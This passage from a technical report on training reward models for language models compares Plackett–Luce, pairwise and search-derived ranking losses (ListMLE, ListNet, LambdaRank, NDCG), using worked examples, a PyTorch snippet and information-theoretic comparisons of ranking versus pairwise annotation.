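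The difference comes from the first choice. With split pairs, C's loss to A cancels its win over D, and its loss to B makes the net push downward. In the Plackett–Luce model, C competes with all the others for first place, and B has 64% of the probability. C's share is only 8.7%, so its failure to come first is weak evidence against it. The two downward pushes on C total 0.201, less than the upward push of 0.269 from beating D.

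The Plackett–Luce loss therefore directs more of the correction at B, the response that caused the mistake. For each unit of upward push on A, it pushes B down by 0.64 units, compared with 0.50 for the split-pairs loss.

The reward in the formula can be a linear function instead of a neural network. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a linear Plackett–Luce model to rankings of language-model responses, using each response's scores on a set of written criteria as its features. The coefficients show how the preferences trade one criterion off against another. For two of the three language models studied, the linear reward model's rankings agreed with those of several neural reward models about as closely as the neural models' rankings agreed with one another.

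### Computing the loss

The stages share most of their work. The denominator at each stage is the sum of exponentials from that position to the end of the ranking, so one running sum from the bottom up gives all of them. In PyTorch:

```
def plackett_luce_loss(r):
    # r has shape (prompts, K); each row is in the annotator's order, best first
    tail = torch.logcumsumexp(r.flip(-1), dim=-1).flip(-1)
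    # tail[:, k] = log of the summed exponentials from position k to the end
    return (tail[:, :-1] - r[:, :-1]).sum(-1).mean()
```

For the running example, `tail` is 2.440, 2.170, 0.313 and −1. Subtracting the scores 1, 2 and 0 from the first three entries gives the three stage losses.

The function works with logarithms because plain exponentials can overflow. Scores of 101, 102, 100 and 99 have the same loss as the original scores, but $e^{102}$ is too large for a 32-bit number. Subtracting the highest score before exponentiating prevents the overflow, but if the lower-ranked responses score far below the top one, their exponentials round to zero and the logarithm of their sum is minus infinity. A cumulative log-sum-exp avoids both problems by rescaling at each step.

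*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a version that loops over the stages and computes each denominator separately. It is equally stable, and for rankings of four to nine responses, the extra additions take almost no compute compared with running the language model.

Both versions need the scores in the annotator's order, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the annotator ranks the third response best, followed by the first, second and fourth. Counting from zero, the order is 2, 0, 1, 3, but the list of each response's rank is 1, 2, 0, 3. Using the ranks in place of the order trains the model on a different ranking without raising an error. A test on data already sorted from best to worst won't catch the mistake, because the two lists are then identical.

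Summing over stages also gives long rankings more weight. When all scores are equal, the loss is log K!, which is 3.2 for four responses and 12.8 for nine. Roitman's code divides the loss by K − 1, which reduces these values to 1.06 and 1.60, so long rankings still get somewhat more weight. The loss does put all of a prompt's responses in the same update, so it automatically has the benefit of InstructGPT's grouping.

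### Partial rankings

Annotators often rank only the top few responses. The likelihood then includes only the stages they completed. According to *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015), this shortened product equals the summed probability of every full ranking that begins the same way, so stopping early introduces no bias.

If the annotator in the running example names only A and B as the top two, the loss is 1.440 + 0.170 = 1.610. The gradients on A and B stay the same, but C's becomes +0.201 and D's becomes +0.074. Gradient descent now lowers C's score because the loss no longer includes C's win over D, which would raise it.

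The trainer has to know why a response has no rank. If the annotator read it but didn't rank it, it belongs in the denominators, because the annotator's preference for the ranked responses is evidence about it, but if the annotator never saw it, the trainer should leave it out. Roitman recommends ranking only the top three of eight responses to save annotation time with little loss of quality, but gives no measurements.

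### Ties

A tie can mean that the annotator didn't determine the order, or that the responses are equally good, and these two readings lead to different losses.

If a tie means only that the order is unknown, the trainer adds up the probabilities of all the orders consistent with the tie. Suppose the annotator puts A first and D last and ties B with C. The two possible orders, A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D, have probabilities of 14.6% and 2.6%, so the loss is −log 0.172 = 1.76. The sum is simpler for a tie at the bottom of a ranking, because the probabilities of the tied responses' possible orders add up to 1. An annotator who picks one winner out of nine responses and ties the other eight has made a best-of-nine choice, and the likelihood keeps only the first stage. Large ties near the top are harder to compute, since eight tied responses above a ninth have 40,320 possible orders.

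If a tie means equal quality, the trainer can average the losses of the possible orders instead of adding up their probabilities. For two responses tied at the bottom, the last stage becomes $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, the soft-label loss that Cohere used. This term pulls the two scores together, whereas adding up the probabilities at that stage has no effect on the gap between them.

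A third approach treats a tie as a possible outcome of each choice. In the model behind *Modelling rankings in R*, the judge can pick a single item or a tied group at each stage. The group's weight is the geometric mean of its members' strengths, multiplied by a parameter δ that reflects how common ties are. For two responses,

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i + p_j + \delta\sqrt{p_i p_j}}.$$

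With δ = 1, two equally good responses tie a third of the time, but only 18% of the time if one's reward is three points higher. So a reported tie is evidence that the rewards are similar, and the absence of a tie is weak evidence that they differ.

### Best-of-K choice in the first language-model experiments

When the annotator names only the best response b, the loss is the first stage alone:

$$L = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j} - r_b.$$

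In the running example, this loss is 1.44, and its gradients with respect to the scores of A, B, C and D are −0.763, +0.644, +0.087 and +0.032. B receives 84% of the downward push on the scores. If the trainer instead converts the same choice into three pairs, A against each of the others, B receives 65% and C and D share the other 35%.

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward models with this loss in 2019, for K = 4. The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign, so it has to be maximised rather than minimised. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and initialised the reward model from its weights. They trained the reward model for one epoch, in batches of 8 choices for two writing-style tasks and 32 for two summarisation tasks. They rescaled its scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the original language model, because the scale could otherwise change each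 time they retrained it.

They first tested the method with a simulated annotator, a sentiment classifier that always picked the most positive of the four texts. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the language model did nearly as well as when it trained directly on the classifier's scores.

The experiments with human annotators covered four tasks. In the two style tasks, annotators picked the most positive or the most vividly descriptive continuation of a book excerpt. In the two summarization tasks, they picked the best summary of a Reddit post or a news article. The table shows how often people preferred the resulting model's text to the alternatives.

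| Task | Human choices | Against the original model | Against a model trained on reference summaries | Against the text's first three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive style | 5,000 | 88% | – | – |
| Descriptive style | 5,000 | 86% | – | – |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 96% | 97% | 45% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 91% | 80% | 40% |

For style, chance could explain the difference between models trained on 5,000 and 20,000 choices. People preferred the 5,000-choice model 48% of the time for positive style and 47% for descriptive style. For summaries, more data had an inconsistent effect. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-choice model beat the 15,000-choice model in 79% of comparisons but beat the 30,000-choice model in only 40%.

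The summarisation models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries and 98% of those in the news summaries. Annotators preferred these summaries to the human-written references by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and they blamed the result on the quality of the data. They did not train a pairwise reward model for comparison, so the experiments show that the four-way loss works, but not whether it works better or worse than a pairwise loss.

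### The move to pairs

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier project, switched to having annotators compare two summaries at a time and training with the logistic loss. Their dataset had 64,832 comparisons. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback wrote Reddit summaries that people preferred to the human-written references 61% of the time. This time, the researchers' own judgements largely matched the annotators'.

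The switch to pairs was one of several changes. The team also used new models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, collected labels in large batches instead of continuously during training, gave the language model and the network that estimates its future reward separate weights, and trained and monitored the annotators much more closely. It attributed the better data to batch collection and closer contact with annotators, and did not list the number of options as a reason.

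The agreement figures support that explanation. Two researchers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 61% of the time in 2019, and the same one out of two 73% of the time in 2020. Guessing would give 25% and 50%, so both figures are a little under half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement between a researcher and an annotator rose from at most 46% in 2019 to 77% in 2020, or from at most 28% of the way to 54%. The annotators' judgements had therefore moved closer to the researchers', but choosing between two summaries does not seem to have been much more reliable in itself.

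When Ouyang and colleagues returned to showing several responses at once, they kept the pairwise loss. According to Lambert, the popular early chat models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss based on the Plackett–Luce model, in a setup that Zhu, Jiao and Jordan formalised in 2023.

### Ranking from the bottom up

An annotator could also build a ranking by discarding the worst response, then the worst of those left. *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) turns this into a loss by making the probability of discarding a response proportional to $e^{-r}$:

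$$L_{\text{elim}} = \sum_{k=2}^{K}\left[r_k + \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-r_j}\right].$$

This reversed model gives different probabilities from the usual one. On the running example, the annotator's order has a probability of 11.5% instead of 14.6%, and the loss is 2.16 instead of 1.92. The gradient on C is +0.10, so this loss lowers C's score where the usual one raises it. Ragain and Ugander cite a proof by Luce that, for three or more items, the two models agree only when every ranking is equally likely.

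The Plackett–Luce loss is larger when the annotator ranks a high-scoring response last than when they make the mirror-image mistake of ranking a low-scoring response first. This is because Gumbel noise has a long upper tail, so a poor response can fairly easily look good by chance, but a good response rarely looks terrible. Suppose the reward model scores four responses 2, 1, 0 and −3, and the annotator puts the lowest-scoring one first and the others in score order. The Plackett–Luce loss is 6.1. If the scores are instead 3, 0, −1 and −2, and the annotator puts the highest-scoring one last and the others in score order, the loss is 12.1, because the annotator passed over the highest-scoring response three times. The split-pairs loss is 2.14 in both cases, since the difference between two Gumbel errors is symmetric.

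Training with the Plackett–Luce loss therefore penalises a reward model more for overrating the worst response than for missing the best one. Training with an elimination-based loss does the opposite. Plackett–Luce is the standard model, but it doesn't always fit people's rankings better. On a well-known dataset of sushi rankings, Ragain and Ugander found that models built on elimination fit slightly better than models built on selection.

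### No absolute scale

Adding a constant $c$ to every score leaves the Plackett–Luce likelihood unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of each stage are both multiplied by $e^c$ and the factor cancels, just as it does for pairs. Roitman gives this likelihood but wrongly says in the same section that listwise training improves calibration because listwise models "learn absolute reward scale", while pairwise models learn only differences in reward.

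*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) states the same fact in terms of strengths, where multiplying them all by the same positive constant does not change the probability of any ranking. This is also why the gradients in the running example add up to zero, as they do for every ranking. The loss therefore never pushes the scores of a prompt's responses up or down together.

"Scale" could also mean the size of the gaps between scores. The Plackett–Luce model determines these gaps, but Bradley–Terry determines the same ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes a milder claim, that the Plackett–Luce model captures "relative margins" for all the responses at once. That is accurate for the fitted model, but a single ranking contains no margins. The ranking A, B, C, D is the same whether A was far better than B or barely better. As with pairs, the size of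 a gap can be estimated only from how consistent many judgements are.

Making scores comparable across prompts requires information that rankings lack, such as ratings on a fixed scale or a judgement of whether each response is acceptable.

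## Ranking losses taken from search engines

A search engine scores every document for a query and lists the documents from highest to lowest score. A reward model scores responses to a prompt in the same way, so losses developed for search can train reward models with their formulas unchanged.

Much of the recent work with these losses skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, a response's score is β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], where π(y|x) is its probability under the model being trained and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) and *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) use this score in the search losses. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026)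 instead uses the losses to train separate reward models, which score explanations of why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another. The formulas below work with either kind of score.

### RankNet and ListMLE

RankNet, from 2005, applies the logistic loss to every pair of documents with different labels. In the form given by Burges (2010) in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, it is the split-pairs loss without the averaging and with a constant that sets the steepness of the logistic curve. It needs only judgements of which document in a pair is better, and these can contradict each other. Like Cohere's soft-label loss, it also accepts a probability as the target for a pair, such as the share of judges who preferred the first document.

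Burges's team at first updated the network after every pair of documents. Switching to one update per query cut the training time from nearly quadratic in the number of documents to nearly linear. OpenAI grouped the pairs from each prompt in the same way for InstructGPT.

ListMLE is another name for the Plackett–Luce likelihood. *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) introduced it for search. It needs an order of documents but no relevance grades. When their documents had only three grades, Xia and colleagues randomly picked one order consistent with the grades, which trains the model on arbitrary distinctions between documents with the same grade.

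### ListNet

ListNet, which Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, proposed, needs a number $y_i$ for each response. It converts both the labels and the scores into probabilities with a softmax and compares them by cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_i P_y(i)\,\log P_r(i), \qquad P_y(i)=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}, \qquad P_r(i)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

Each probability is the chance that a response ranks first. The full version of the loss compares probabilities for every possible order, and nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways. *Top-Rank Enhanced Listwise Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (2017) gives the growth in the number of orders as the reason for using only first-place probabilities.

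The gradient with respect to $r_i$ is $P_r(i) - P_y(i)$. In the running example, the current scores for A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 0 and −1. If their labels are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gradients are −0.407 for A, +0.407 for B, and zero for C and D, whose shares already match their targets.

The gradient vanishes only when the scores equal the labels plus a constant, so training makes the gaps between rewards match the gaps between labels. Dividing the labels by three keeps their order but flattens the target. The gradients for A, B, C and D become −0.148, +0.368, −0.110 and −0.110, so training raises the scores of C and D as well as A.

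Xia and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels matters. They generated lists of 15 items and converted each item's position k into a label in five ways. ListNet put all 15 items in the right order in 77% of test lists when the label was 15 − k, and in 92% when it was the square root of 15 − k. ListMLE, which needs no conversion, also reached 92%.

They also object that ListNet can penalise a correct order more than a wrong one. If two responses have labels 1 and 0, a four-point lead for the better one gives a loss of 1.09, while a one-point lead for the worse one gives 1.04. This is a flaw if the labels are arbitrary, but not if the target is the share of annotators who chose each response as the best. In that case ListNet is the average best-of-K choice loss, and an excessive lead should have a high loss.

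### NDCG

Search researchers usually evaluate a ranking with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each document contributes a gain that depends on its label, divided by a discount that grows with its position:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}},$$

where $\tau_i$ is the document's position when the scores determine the order. Labels of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0, and the first four positions multiply them by 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431.

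| Order by score | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 7 + 1.893 + 0.5 + 0 = 9.393 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 3 + 4.417 + 0.5 + 0 = 7.917 | 0.843 |
| A, B, D, C | 7 + 1.893 + 0 + 0.431 = 9.324 | 0.993 |

The penalty for swapping the top two responses is about 21 times the penalty for swapping the bottom two. The gains account for a factor of 4 and the discounts for a factor of 5.3.

A change to a ranking can reduce the number of misordered pairs and still lower NDCG. Burges describes a list in which moving the top result down three places and the lowest relevant one up five reduces the pairwise errors from 13 to 11. These counts are consistent with a list whose two relevant pages start at positions 1 and 15, in which case the move lowers NDCG from 0.77 to 0.44.

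Gradient descent can't optimize NDCG directly. A small change in the scores usually doesn't change the order, so the gradient is zero, and when two documents swap places, NDCG jumps.

### LambdaRank and LambdaLoss

LambdaRank avoids this problem by specifying the gradient instead of the loss. It takes RankNet's correction for each pair and multiplies it by the change in NDCG that would result from swapping the two responses in the model's current order:

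$$\lambda_{ij} = \sigma(-(r_i-r_j)) \cdot |\Delta\text{NDCG}_{ij}|.$$

This is the upward push on the better response i and the downward push on j. In the running example, the model's order is B, A, C, D:

| Pair | RankNet correction | Change in NDCG | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.731 | 0.157 | 0.115 |
| A, C | 0.269 | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| A, D | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.018 |
| B, C | 0.119 | 0.106 | 0.013 |
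| B, D | 0.047 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| C, D | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The resulting gradients are −0.155 for A, +0.094 for B, +0.033 for C and +0.028 for D. C's ranking above D has almost no effect on these gradients, so training lowers C's score slightly more than D's.

For a fixed order, these are the gradients of the RankNet loss with each pair weighted by its change in NDCG. The weights jump whenever the order changes, which makes it unclear what LambdaRank minimises overall. LambdaLoss, from 2018, is a family of weighted pairwise losses that puts the method on a firmer footing. *Context-Aware Learning to Rank with Self-Attention* (2020) describes RankNet and LambdaRank as special cases of it. The version that Liu, Qin and colleagues applied to language models is

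$$L = \sum_{y_i>y_j} \left|2^{y_i}-2^{y_j}\right| \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right| \log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right).$$

### Smooth versions of NDCG

Another approach replaces the sorting step with a smooth approximation and maximises the result. ApproxNDCG estimates each position as

$$\hat\tau_i = 1 + \sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(\alpha(r_j-r_i)),$$

which is one plus a soft count of the responses that score higher. With α = 1, the positions in the running example are 1.44 for B, 2.12 for A, 2.88 for C and 3.56 for D. The approximate NDCG is 0.757, against the exact 0.843. A larger α gives a closer approximation but a weaker gradient between responses whose scores are far apart. Zhao and colleagues used α = 25 for their DPO-style scores. On the running example, where neighbouring scores are a full point apart, that setting would leave almost no gradient.

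NeuralNDCG, the loss in their main method, instead computes the probability that each response holds each position. In the running example, with the smoothing parameter at 1, B has a 72% probability of being first, A has 27% and C has 1%. NeuralNDCG then rescales the probabilities so that each response's probabilities over the positions add up to 1. The gain at first place is the average of the responses' gains, weighted by their rescaled probabilities of being first.

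### Errors at the top and at the bottom

Suppose one reward model swaps A and B, as in the running example, and another scores the responses 2, 1, −1 and 0, which swaps C and D by the same margin. The losses treat the two errors very differently:

| Loss | A and B swapped | C and D swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Split-pairs (RankNet) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| ListMLE | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| ListNet, above its minimum | 0.41 | 0.06 |
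| LambdaLoss, weighted by change in NDCG | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1 − NDCG | 0.157 | 0.007 |

With LambdaRank weights, the misordered pair supplies 64% of the total correction when it is at the top of the ranking and 4% when it is at the bottom. With RankNet, it supplies 47% in both cases. ListMLE penalises the bottom error more, because the Plackett–Luce likelihood falls most when the reward model overrates the worst response. A listwise loss therefore does not necessarily give more weight to errors at the top.

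### What graded labels add

Liu and colleagues point out that a loss based only on order treats labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. In LambdaLoss, the gain factor for the top two responses is 58 times smaller in the second list, so near-ties have little influence. This should help when the order of near-tied responses is mostly noise, as Devine's repeated GPT-4 rankings suggest.

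The benefit depends on how the labels are produced. For their main experiments, Liu and colleagues had an 11-billion-parameter model compare all pairs among eight responses, and they labeled each response with its average probability of winning. These labels carry information about how far apart the responses are. For another dataset they had only human rankings of three responses. The same procedure then gives labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17 every time, so the labels contain only the order.

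Rating scales are also only ordinal. A 5 is better than a 4 and a 4 is better than a 3, but the steps may not be equal. NDCG's exponential gain sets the sizes of these steps anyway. On a scale from 1 to 5, moving from 4.25 to 4.75 adds 9.5 times as much gain as moving from 1 to 1.5. The relative weight of a mistake also depends on the range of the labels. If the running example used labels of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0, swapping the top two responses would lower NDCG by 8 times as much as swapping the bottom two, instead of 21 times.

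ListNet trains the differences between rewards to match the assumed distances between responses. In one of Bailleux and colleagues' examples, a good explanation has a label of 0.92 and a nonsensical one about penguin migration has 0.14. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly gives the two explanations rewards 0.78 apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap implies that people would prefer the good explanation only 69% of the time.

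A trainer can collect some direct comparisons, measure how often people prefer, say, a response rated 5 to one rated 4, and use those frequencies as RankNet's target probabilities instead of guessing them.

### Which losses recover the true rewards

If annotators rank according to the Plackett–Luce model, only some of these losses lead to the true rewards, up to a constant, given unlimited data:

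| Loss | Labels it needs | What it emphasises | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet on all pairs | Which of two is better | All pairs equally | Rewards |
| ListMLE | Full order, or the top few | Each successive choice | Rewards |
| ListNet | A number per response | Responses with high labels | Rewards, if the labels are true rewards or the targets are first-choice shares |
| LambdaRank, LambdaLoss | Grades | Pairs near the top with different grades | A good order, with distorted gaps |
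| ApproxNDCG, NeuralNDCG | Grades | Top positions | A good order |

LambdaRank's gains distort the fit when the trainer derives them from each annotator's ranking, because a pair then counts more when the annotator ranks its two responses far apart. For three responses with strengths 4, 2 and 1 and gains of 3, 1 and 0 by rank, the weighted odds of the strongest ranking above the weakest are 4.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The discounts don't cause this distortion because they depend on the model's own order, so they change how much a pair counts but not which score gap fits it best.

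ApproxNDCG discards the size of the gaps. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A scores 0.04 points above B, or 4.6 points above if the majority is 99%. In both cases, ApproxNDCG, with a gain of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other, keeps widening A's lead without limit.

The likelihood losses have the opposite limitation. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019) describes ListMLE as disconnected from ranking metrics, and ListNet as only loosely related to them in general. But a trainer can make ListMLE give more weight to the top ranks by multiplying the loss of each stage by a fixed weight. The true rewards still minimise the weighted loss, because each stage is a valid softmax choice and the same rewards minimise all of them. With NDCG's discounts of 1, 0.63 and 0.5 as weights, the loss is 1.70 for the top error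 in the table of swaps and 1.35 for the bottom one.

When people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the weights on pairs affect the learned reward even with unlimited data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting reward then depends on how often the training data includes each response. Weighting some pairs more heavily has a similar effect, so a top-weighted loss moves the unavoidable errors towards the bottom of the ranking.

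### The case for top-weighting

In search, the discount reflects the fact that people read results from the top and often stop early. *Top-k Consistency of Learning to Rank Methods* (Xia, Liu and Li, 2016) justifies focusing on the first k positions in the same way. *TPO* (2024), which applies LambdaLoss to trees of reasoning steps, extends the argument to language models and criticises other losses for ignoring absolute positions. But nobody reads down a reward model's list, so top-weighting must be justified by how developers use the scores.

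When a reward model is used to pick the best of many samples, only the highest-scoring response matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that for this kind of use, learning the reward up to any order-preserving transformation is enough.

The best responses in a short training list, however, are usually worse than the best in a large sample. On average, the best of four random responses falls at the 80th percentile of the model's output and the second best at the 60th, whereas the best of 64 falls at about the 98th. A loss that concentrates on the top two of four therefore mostly teaches the reward model to distinguish between decent responses. Collecting better responses addresses the problem more directly. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 refine written grading criteria by comparing two responses to each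 prompt, then used the criteria as the reward. The language model trained on this reward won 36.8% of comparisons with a reference model when the two responses came from a stronger model, and 33.5% when they came from a weaker one.

The same study extends the argument to reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal language model multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so errors among high-scoring responses have an exponentially larger effect. According to the study's formula, if true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a perfect reward model gives a 90% win rate over the original model. Reversing the order of the worst half of the responses leaves the win rate at 90%, but reversing the best half cuts it to 60%.

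How much the top of the ranking matters also depends on the training objective. According to *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), standard methods raise the average reward, while the objective it proposes combines the gradients for best-of-k sampling over many values of k. Errors among the highest scores should matter more under the proposed objective.

Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between a reward model's scores as well as their order. The formula in *Chasing the Tail* assumes that the scores have the same distribution as the true rewards, which rules out errors in the gaps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study those errors in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and prove that a reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy can still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the language model is likely to write.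 The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. Normalising the scores can correct their overall scale, but not the relative sizes of the gaps.

NDCG can't detect such errors, because search metrics depend on the scores only through their sorted order (Burges, Ragno and Le, *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*). Suppose the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 3, 2.9, 0.1 and 0. Its NDCG is a perfect 1, and choosing the response with the highest score gives A, the best of the four. But if the four responses start out equally likely and β is 1, ideal training on the true rewards would produce A 64% of the time and B 24%, while training on the model's scores would produce A 50% of the time and B 45%.

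## How much a ranking of K responses teaches in theory

A full ranking of nine responses gives the results of 36 pairwise comparisons, but it contains much less information than 36 separate judgements would. If the nine responses are equally good and people rank as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, the ranking contains about as much information as 12 independent comparisons. The split-pairs loss uses about 11 comparisons' worth of that information. If an annotator names only the best of the nine, that choice contains less information than two independent comparisons.

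### Counting a ranking in pairwise comparisons

These figures were calculated for this report, not taken from a published table. The calculation uses Fisher information, which is the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at the true rewards. With many judgements of the same kind, the best possible estimate of a reward gap has a variance of about 1/(n × information), where n is the number of judgements.

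One pairwise comparison provides σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) of information about the gap Δ. This equals 1/4 when the two responses are equally good, so an estimate of the gap from 100 comparisons has a standard error of 0.2. When the gap is 3, the information falls to 0.045, because the annotator's choice is nearly certain in advance.

With K responses, the information forms a K × K matrix. If all K have the same true reward, a ranking's information spreads evenly over the differences between them. The sum of the matrix's diagonal entries is then enough to compare a ranking with randomly chosen pairs of the same responses:

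1. A pairwise comparison puts 1/4 in the diagonal entries of both responses, for a total of 1/2.
2. At a stage of the Plackett–Luce model with m responses left, each wins with probability 1/m. Its diagonal entry is the variance of that outcome, (1/m)(1 − 1/m), and the m entries add up to 1 − 1/m.
3. A full ranking passes through the stages m = K, K − 1, …, 2. Adding them up gives

$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right) = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K.$$

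4. Dividing by the 1/2 for a single comparison shows that a full ranking is worth 2(K − H_K) comparisons.

A best-of-K choice includes only the stage with all K responses, so it is worth 2(K − 1)/K comparisons. The next part derives the table's figure for split pairs.

| K | Pairs in the ranking | Full ranking, Plackett–Luce loss | Full ranking, split-pairs loss | Best-of-K choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
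| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.81 | 7.88 | 1.71 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.78 |

Each stage is worth less than two comparisons, so each response added to a ranking contributes less than two comparisons' worth of information, however many new pairs it creates. A best-of-K choice is also always worth less than two comparisons.

The same sum works for partial rankings. When eight responses are equally good, ranking only the top three, as Roitman recommends, gives as much information as 5.1 comparisons, about half of the 10.6 from ranking all eight.

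Turning a best-of-K choice into K − 1 pairs adds no information. When the rewards are equal, it also loses none, so the three pairs from a four-way choice are together worth 1.5 independent comparisons. At that rate, the roughly 137,000 pairs that Verhoeven and colleagues derived from Community Alignment would be worth about 69,000 independent ones.

### What splitting the ranking costs

The split-pairs loss is not the negative log-likelihood of a ranking, so its curvature alone does not determine how accurate the estimates are. Two quantities matter: the average curvature of the loss, A, and the variance of its gradient from one ranking to the next, V. After n rankings, the estimates have a variance of about

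$$\frac{1}{n}\,A^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance. For a true likelihood, A and V are equal and the formula reduces to the inverse of the Fisher information.

The curvature of the split-pairs loss is the same as for K(K − 1)/2 independent comparisons. The gradient is noisier. For each response, it depends on the number of pairs the response won. If all responses are equally good, that number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to K − 1, with a variance of (K² − 1)/12. If the K − 1 pairs were independent coin flips, the variance would be only (K − 1)/4. The ratio of the two is (K + 1)/3, so the effective number of comparisons is

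$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{3}{K+1} = \frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}.$$

The extra noise arises because a response that happens to impress an annotator wins all its pairs at once. For nine responses, the gradient's variance is 3.3 times what it would be if the 36 pairs were independent, so standard errors that assume independence are too small by a factor of 1.8.

The split-pairs loss recovers 94% of the information that the Plackett–Luce loss does for four responses and 87.5% for nine. The share approaches 75% for very long rankings. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* shows that the split-pairs loss only matches each item's average rank, so it doesn't use all the information in the order.

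This loss of information is small for common group sizes. With rankings of four responses, a trainer could make up for it by collecting 6% more rankings.

### How much weight a longer ranking deserves

When responses have equal rewards, the most accurate way to combine rankings of different lengths is to weight each prompt's average pairwise loss by its effective number of comparisons. A ranking of nine then counts 10.8/3.6 = 3 times as much as a ranking of four. InstructGPT weights the two equally, while adding up the losses from all pairs makes the ranking of nine count six times as much.

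Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, use a weight of 1/(K − 1) per pair, which makes the longer ranking count 2.25 times as much. Suppose half of a dataset's rankings have four responses and half have nine:

| Weighting of the pairs | Ranking of nine relative to ranking of four | Information kept, relative to the best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Average per prompt (InstructGPT) | 1 | 75% |
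| 1/(K − 1) per pair (Hajek and colleagues) | 2.25 | 98% |
| Effective number of comparisons | 3 | 100% |
| Sum of all pairs | 6 | 94% |

In this idealised setting, averaging loses more information than counting every pair fully. InstructGPT's averaging may still help for other reasons, such as keeping one prompt from dominating an update. The Plackett–Luce loss needs no correction if the trainer adds up its stages. Dividing the sum by K − 1, as Roitman's code does, loses about a fifth of the information in the same mixture.

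### A linear reward on fixed features

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analysed both losses for a simplified reward model. The reward of response y to prompt x is θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d numbers that describes the prompt and response, for example the output of a language model without its last layer. Training learns only the weights θ. Annotators rank K responses to each of n prompts, and their rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model with the true weights θ*.

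They measure error through the gaps between responses to the same prompt. Write Σ for the average of (φ_j − φ_k)(φ_j − φ_k)ᵀ over all pairs in all rankings. Then

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2 = (\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$$

is the mean squared error of the estimated reward gaps over those pairs.

Their Theorem 4.1 covers the Plackett–Luce loss and Theorem 4.2 the split-pairs loss. Leaving out a regularisation term, each holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

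$$\text{Plackett–Luce:}\quad \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma \le C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma_1^2\, n}}$$

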